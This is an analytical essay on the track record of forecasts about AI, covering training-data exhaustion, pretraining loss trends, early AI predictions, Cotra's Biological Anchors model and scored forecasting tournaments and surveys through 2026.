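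Their 2022 paper separately estimated that there were about 5 to 17 trillion words of high-quality text, meaning books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and carefully filtered web pages. They expected developers to exhaust it before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050.

The 2024 version dropped that division because developers had found that well-filtered web text could train models about as well as the prized sources. Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the roughly 250 billion pages in Google's index by the average amount of text per page, which gave about 500 trillion tokens. They assumed that filtering would keep 10 to 40% of these. Other researchers had found that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on new text, so the team multiplied the remainder by three to five. The result was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a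 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that training would reach this limit between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

The date comes from the same kind of calculation as Hubbert's. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the largest training sets were growing about 2.4-fold a year. They would therefore reach a stock of S trillion tokens after

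ln(S/15) / ln(2.4)

years. For 300 trillion, that is 3.4 years. For 100 trillion it is 2.2 years, and for 1,000 trillion 4.8 years. A tenfold uncertainty about the amount of text moves the date by only 2.6 years, so a correct date would again be weak evidence that the estimate of the stock was correct.

Developers used text about as fast as the 2022 paper expected. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is in the middle of the paper's estimated range for the stock of high-quality text. In 2025 Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, above the top of that range. Yet developers did not run out, because the supply of text that counts as high-quality grows as methods improve, as oil reserves do.

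It is too early to judge the 2024 version of the forecast. The leading American companies no longer publish the size of their training sets. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that frontier models are trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens. If that is accurate, data use has already reached the lower part of the 2024 range, though the total may include AI-generated text.

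### Substitutes for new human text

Buyers of scarce metals look for substitutes when prices rise, and AI developers have looked for them too. They have four main ones.

One possible source of more training data is text written by AI models, called synthetic data. In 2024 a paper in Nature reported that models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output got steadily worse, which is called model collapse. Other researchers soon found that this didn't happen if developers kept the human text and added synthetic text to it, which is closer to what companies do. Developers can therefore use synthetic data this way without causing collapse, but the finding doesn't show how much new human text a given amount can replace. Patel and Han didn't test this, and they warn that pretraining progress could stall if the gains are small, though they have no particular reason to expect it.

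Reinforcement learning needs far less text than pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text. A developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, such as writing programs that must pass a test, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss after pretraining, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. This is the clearest evidence that a model can improve a great deal without better pretraining. However, it covers only two models from one company, and it can't show how well reinforcement learning works on tasks whose answers nobody can check.

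Developers can also let a model compute for longer before it answers. Companies adopted this at about the same time as heavier reinforcement learning, so the two effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around then on three of four measures. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, these substitutes improve some abilities much more than others.

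Finally, developers can choose better text and help models learn more from it. Patel and Han trained small models with the public data and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed to reach the same ability by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, these made training about 44 times more efficient in six years, nearly doubling its efficiency every year. But the test measured savings in computation, not in text, and used easy, mostly multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han also expect careful selection to matter less for large models. A large model has enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well, and a developer who discards most of the available text has to repeat the rest dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality.

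### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

A shortage of text should show up first in pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

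On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released its record of this measure, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that companies should use the measure to set shared safety limits. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

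METR's analysts fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster.

Standard scaling laws suggest the opposite. They describe loss as

L = E + kC^(−a)

where C is the computation used in training, E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, and k and a are constants. If C grows by the same percentage every year, the removable part shrinks by a fixed percentage. For example, if that part is 0.40 and shrinks by 10% a year, the loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. For the fall to speed up sevenfold instead, computation must have grown much faster than before, or developers must have found better methods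 or data.

The faster progress may partly have been catching up. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that its president described as two years of research arriving at once. On this view, accumulated ordinary progress appeared within a few months. The figures fit this fairly well. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15, an average of a little over 0.04 a year. That is about twice the earlier rate METR measured and less than a third of the later one. If the company was catching up, the faster rate should not last, so the next year of data will help to settle this.

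The measurements have problems too. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, so the results may not hold for other kinds of text. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artefact. Loss also doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which includes a falling curve for Anthropic's models.

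The record is still evidence against the view that pretraining had reached its limit. Pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as one would expect from a shortage of text, but then it improved quickly. OpenAI doesn't publish what its models train on, so outsiders can't tell whether it found more text, generated its own or made better use of the text it had.

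### Which part of each forecast failed

Huber and Mills didn't need to estimate a fixed stock of electricity, since utilities can build more power stations. They got the rate of use wrong because they guessed at quantities that Koomey could measure. Koomey's rebuttal was right about the level of demand, and the later studies were right that efficiency had held it down. But many readers wrongly assumed that efficiency would keep pace with whatever people did with computers next.

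The 2022 paper was roughly right about how fast developers would use text but wrong about how much was available. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that the growth of models might slow unless developers found new sources of data or learned to use data much more efficiently, and developers have done some of both. People who left out that condition when they repeated the date for running out of text made the forecast sound like a prediction that progress would stop.

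Most of the substitutes, though, replace text with computation, which takes electricity. Developers generate synthetic text, run millions of attempts at a problem and let a model work for longer on each answer. According to Modern Power Systems, the IEA expects AI's electricity use to triple by 2030, partly because of AI agents, even though each task needs less electricity. These methods have eased the data shortage but made an electricity shortage more likely. Electricity may also be harder to replace, since a company can write new training problems in weeks but a grid connection may take years.

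## Long-range forecasts of human-level AI, 1957 to 2020

Researchers predicted dates for human-level AI decades before anyone worried about running out of text or electricity for it. The first dates passed long ago and were much too early. Some later forecasters expected human-level AI in the 2050s, and others a century or more away. Those dates are still in the future, but we can already check some of the numbers the forecasts were based on.

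### What the first AI researchers predicted

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of the early predictions that people often cite as proof that AI researchers have always promised too much, and read them in context. He concluded that the AI pioneers were optimistic, most of all between 1956 and 1973, but that later writers often exaggerate their optimism.

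| Forecast made | Forecaster | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Herbert Simon | A computer is world chess champion | By 1967 |
| 1959 | I. J. Good | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon | Machines can do any work a person can | By 1980 |
| 1962 | I. J. Good | Machines start designing better machines | 1978 |
| 1967 | Marvin Minsky | The problem of creating AI is "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
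| 1970 | I. J. Good | A machine far beyond any human intellect | 1984 to 2004 |

All of these forecasts failed. Computer chess took 40 years instead of ten. The mathematician Good was unusual in giving ranges, but even the latest year in his widest range was too early. In 1959 he expected to wait about 20 years, and in 1970 about 24, much as fusion researchers kept expecting a power plant in a few decades.

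Simon's 1960 forecast is among the most quoted. He wrote it while discussing how people and machines would divide up work, and he expected people to keep jobs that needed flexible movement in rough surroundings, face-to-face service and some kinds of problem solving. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. But this context only partly excuses the forecast. Simon was applying the principle of comparative advantage, under which people keep the jobs where machines outdo them least, even if machines could do them all. His list is therefore compatible with the literal claim that machines would be able to do every job, which was badly wrong about 1980.

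The most extreme quotation may not be genuine. In 1970 a *Life* magazine article by Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as promising "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article also misspelled the name of its main subject, the robot Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". It claimed that Shakey could explore the Moon for months without instructions, when the robot could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky later said that he had shared John McCarthy's view that AI would take between four and four hundred years. Muehlhauser couldn't find Minsky expressing that view before 1981, so it's unclear what he expected in 1970, though his 1967 forecast was also bold.

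A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field as a whole believed. About 27% expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. More than half were too early, but the largest group was right. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median forecast was about 2014, which is a large miss but far smaller than the famous quotations would suggest.

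Some early critics also had good reasons for doubt. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day wouldn't lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser thinks he was largely right, for roughly the right reasons. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suspected that tasks such as recognising patterns would need a new kind of computer, in which each function is spread over many components, much as it is in a modern neural network.

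The pioneers' failures are weak evidence that today's dates are too early, because the record comes mainly from one over-optimistic period rather than seventy years of independent failures. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. A search for predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 found only three. The full collection has 65 forecasts, and about 70% of them come from the earliest AI scientists, one close-knit group of futurists and one series of interviews. Researchers who expected slow progress also had less reason to publish a date.

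### A century or more: Hanson's extrapolation

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, tried to replace guesses about the future with judgments about the past. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993 and returned to a conference 21 years after presenting at one. He estimated that his old area had come 5 to 10% of the way to human ability in 20 years, without speeding up, and a few other veterans roughly agreed. If a field covers a fraction p of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the remaining time in years is

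20 × (1 − p)/p

This gives 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson concluded more cautiously that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson kept asking experts until 2017, and their answers varied widely. One said robots had come less than 1% of the way to human ability in grasping objects, another said language processing had come 20%, and two said programs for solving systems of constraints had matched people two decades earlier. Hanson asked about each field as researchers had defined it 20 years before, so that the experts couldn't pick only the areas that had done well. But the percentages were impressions, because nobody had a scale for measuring the distance to human ability.

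The assumption of a constant pace caused the most error. If a field covers 0.5% of the distance to human-level AI each year and has 90% left, it needs 180 years at that pace, but fewer than 24 if the pace doubles every five years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* compares Hanson's survey with a larger one from 2016. In Hanson's, 44% of those who answered the question said progress was accelerating, against 67% in the larger survey. Simple extrapolation gives 372 years from Hanson's survey and 36 from the larger one.

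Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, also noted that AI experts who were asked directly for a date typically said 30 or 40 years, which is hard to reconcile with 5 to 10% progress in 20 years. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have come from slow fields or included researchers who were hard to impress.

Most of Hanson's century is still to come, so his conclusion hasn't failed yet. But his method already looks poor, because language models soon learned to do things that nobody would have expected from the experts' past rate of progress. Erdil contrasts Hanson's method with a 1999 forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who estimated the brain's speed at about 10^16 operations a second, extended the trend in computer prices and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Several forecasters in 2026 give dates close to 2029.

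### How Biological Anchors worked

Kurzweil asked when computers would be as fast as a brain. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked the more useful question of when developers could afford the computation to train a "transformative" model. She defined this as a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Four of her six estimates, or anchors, use the formula

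training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much data as a person does in one second. H is the horizon, the number of these seconds needed to tell whether a change to the model helped. N is the number of trials of that length in training, which rises with the size of the model. If F is 10^16, H is 30 seconds and N is 3 × 10^14, training takes their product, about 10^32 operations. If H is eight hours instead, training takes roughly a thousand times as many operations.

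The other two anchors count computation directly, either in one person's brain from birth to age 32 or in all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Epoch AI gives the middle value and weight of each anchor:

| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
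| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | Not given | 10% |

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. The middle of the combined distribution was near 10^35 operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, roughly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) fewer.

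Next, she estimated when someone could pay for it. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025, and spending to double about every two years after that until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling a millionfold. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years.

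The model gave about an 8% chance that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Its median was 2052, which Ajeya Cotra rounded to 2050. In her post introducing the draft, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux", and in 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

### Which inputs held up

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy. Davidson measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with the quality of the algorithms, and allowed for AI speeding up AI research. This moved the median forecast to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with newer data. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson had expected.

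Actual growth came from a 3.6-fold yearly rise in computation and a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. The forecasters had expected 3.6-fold yearly growth from both combined, with algorithms improving by only about 30% a year. That underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between the two totals, measured on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how long it takes to cross twelve orders of magnitude at different rates.

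| Yearly growth in effective compute | Assumption | Years needed | Starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | The old forecast | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold | The old forecast with threefold algorithmic progress | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold | Measured growth | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's median came later than 2042 because the growth she assumed slows. Her inputs for the years just after 2025 multiply to only about 2.4-fold growth a year, and the limits on spending and prices would eventually reduce that further.

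Cotra's forecasts of spending and computer prices did well. She expected something like the present boom in data centres when few others did. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with those of superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but a run had already cost more than that by 2023. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090. Cotra left out one source of growth, which was that developers also began to train their largest models for longer.

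The twelve orders of magnitude remain almost untested. At a growth rate of 10.7-fold a year, developers would have covered about six of them by 2026, passing the lifetime anchor. AI hasn't yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so Cotra was probably right to give that anchor little weight, but the higher anchors could all still be wrong.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also judges Cotra's date mostly against newer forecasts, and calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. That conclusion is premature, because the answers experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave in spring 2026 still implied that the chance of AGI would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The evidence that Cotra's growth rate was too low is much stronger than the evidence that her date was too late.

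### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra wrote that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, since researchers can improve performance on a narrow, well-defined test more easily than they can improve a general ability.

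Cotra's adjustment was reasonable but went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2012 researchers had already made many of the simple improvements in image recognition, while the most advanced language models had much more room to improve. Older evidence wouldn't have revealed the error either. *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015) cites Grace's 2013 finding that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware to progress in several fields, which is roughly what Cotra assumed.

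Researchers still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a standard estimate of threefold a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023, but calculates a far higher rate for later models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and finds a rate between the two.

| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly gain |
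|---|---|---|
| Cotra's main source | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small language models, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Standard estimate | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks combined | About 6-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Unlike the other rows, the last one measures how much less computation a later developer needs to match an earlier model, which looks easy if the earlier model used more than it needed. Critics of the estimate think that Llama 3.1 and Grok 3 wasted computation and so inflated the result.

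A single rate of algorithmic progress may also be too simple. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, one of the largest gains came in 2017 and 2018, when developers replaced an older type of network with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. If so, some algorithmic progress depends on more computation, and multiplying separate rates for algorithms and computation is only an approximation.

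In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of training compute had usually been too high. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from the same year, attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of AI progress to algorithms.

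This conflicts with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which credits the improvement since 2020 mainly to giant data centres. Kaplan can see at least one company's training records, which outsiders can't. If outsiders have overestimated the computation behind recent models, they have probably also underestimated how much algorithms contributed. But data centres matter for algorithms too, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

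### How the critics did

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's whole model was an elaborate way of assuming that computers would keep getting cheaper. This objection hasn't mattered much so far, since prices have fallen about as Cotra expected. The most important criticism anyone made turned out to be one Nostalgebraist added almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress depended on a single paper about image recognition and that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

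Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the method altogether. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. As of 2026, nothing has clearly done so. Models that reason at length before answering, which arrived in 2024, improved faster than the earlier trend, but they still build on large pretrained networks. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Forecasters have since moved toward the earlier dates his argument implied, mostly because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

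Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research kept Cotra's model but changed its inputs. In 2022 he argued that algorithms were improving faster than she had assumed, and his version gave a median of 2036. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress. If Cotra had entered algorithmic progress as a range from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, the model would have given early dates a much higher probability. Hobbhahn's forecast has done best of the three, although he had two more years of data than Cotra.

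In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. This is a fair defence of the basic idea. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a crude way to build transformative AI, so the year when it becomes affordable is a rough latest date, and an earlier arrival wouldn't refute it. The defence is weaker for the 8% chance by 2030, which many readers took as a forecast.

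### The same mistake as Hubbert's

Hubbert treated the amount of recoverable oil as nearly fixed, although engineers were learning to recover more. Cotra assumed the computation needed for a given AI ability would fall only slowly, although researchers were cutting it by about two thirds a year. Hubbert's forecast was too early because better drilling kept oil production growing long after he expected it to decline, whereas underestimating progress in algorithms tends to make an AI forecast too late.

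As with Hubbert's peak, a large error in the estimated total moves the date only a little. A tenfold error in Cotra's estimate of the computation required moves the date by 1.8 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and by one year if it grows 10.7-fold. An error in the growth rate, by contrast, lengthens or shortens the entire wait. Yet *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time on the computation required and relatively little on the three inputs that determine the growth rate.

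She had some reason to, because her estimates of the computation required covered more than 20 orders of magnitude. Even at the faster rate, crossing that range would take 19 years, so better data on growth wouldn't be enough to determine the date. But forecasters can correct their growth estimates as they go. Hubbert couldn't measure the effect of drilling methods that didn't exist yet, whereas AI researchers can re-estimate algorithmic progress every year, if they can agree on what to measure.

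## Scored forecasts of AI abilities and effects since 2022

Most long-range forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive can't be scored yet, but since 2022 researchers have collected many shorter-range forecasts that can now be checked. Forecasters usually expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did. Most predictions about driverless cars, radiologists and unemployment have overstated the pace of change, although AI companies' revenue grew faster than even enthusiasts expected.

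### The 2022 tournament

Paid forecasters in an early contest run by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt underestimated AI progress on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The best model scored about 7% in 2021. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that machine-learning researchers were better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress.

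The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. They had incentives to be accurate and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

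By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
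| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too pessimistic, and the superforecasters were much worse. If the four results were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same general progress in language models produced all four results, so the real odds are much closer to what a single question would justify, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

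Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate, so the superforecasters weren't poor forecasters in general. Both groups also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50.

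The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules tend to predict well.

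### The 2025 survey

The 421 volunteers in the AI Digest survey had much shorter AI timelines than the superforecasters of 2022. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. They predicted scores for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compared with the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
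| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. The volunteers were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too pessimistic about OSWorld and Cybench. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

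The volunteers did less well on risk. OpenAI rates its models' ability to assist with several kinds of harm, and the volunteers estimated the chance that each rating would rise. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, which gives a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. However, there were only three questions, and OpenAI decides its own ratings.

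The largest errors were about money and public opinion. The volunteers expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. (Annualized revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) The organisers had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. This explains only part of the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold. The volunteers also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

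### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026 they graded their predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measure they divided the actual pace of progress by the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, a milestone that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months.

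OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, up from 72% but well below the scenario's 85%. The authors also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research.

The grade depends heavily on how the results are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The authors reasonably averaged within each category first so that computing power wouldn't dominate. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The grade for time horizons also depends on which version of the forecast is used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the authors' model, but 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

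In August 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%, with a central figure of 75%. It had also dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from grading a different set of predictions.

The authors' dates moved later and then earlier again. When they published the scenario, Lifland's median for an AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030, three years after the scenario's date. By February 2026, Kokotajlo expected fully automated programming in 2029 and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. In August, Kokotajlo calculated that it would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%, and his other methods gave similar dates. The group also announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Some of the authors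 had already been assuming this, but readers couldn't have known.

### The expert panel's forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best source of forecasts from people who don't already expect AI to transform the world within a few years. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025).

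In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year, at a success rate of 80% instead of the usual 50%. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median forecasters expected by the end of the year had therefore happened with more than seven months left.

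The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, as METR originally estimated. By November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would have turned 1.5 hours into more than seven by the end of the year. The experts seem to have correctly extended an old trend.

Their earlier forecasts of test scores were also too low. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2026, and 33% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and 14% would have meant solving two.

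The forecast for FrontierMath was more clearly wrong. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to solve 75% of the benchmark's ordinary problems by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the benchmark's hardest section, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

Forecasters who expected fast progress were surprised too. Ajeya Cotra came third among the 421 volunteers in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she made forecasts for the year. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

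### The odds on a Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts gave LEAP their estimates of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

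On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. That proof has also passed a computer check.

Even so, LEAP's question hasn't been settled. It resolves "yes" only if the Clay Institute reports that someone has found a solution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that under Clay's rules, a proof must appear in a suitable publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis "a moment of enormous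 historic significance". In the same update, the institute says it expects understanding the proof to be arduous and defends its unhurried evaluation.

Dan Mayland, the superforecaster interviewed by the Forecasting Research Institute, had read these rules closely. He gave only 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 forecast will almost certainly prove right, although AI had produced two proofs by then. The 2030 question is still undecided, because a proof that a journal publishes after 2028 would come too late.

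The experts' odds for 2027 and 2030 are therefore weak evidence of when they expected a proof, since many of the lower forecasts relied on the two-year rule. The odds for 2040 are better evidence because the rule should hardly matter by then. Yet the median expert still saw a 40% chance that AI wouldn't have helped to solve even one problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put that chance at 70% or more. If a 60% chance by 2040 is spread evenly over the years, the chance in the first year is about 6%, and OpenAI's proof came a week before that year ended.

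Many of the more confident forecasters cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems and might do so within a year and a half. Others dismissed this as company talk. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. A different company solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 20 months after Hassabis's prediction.

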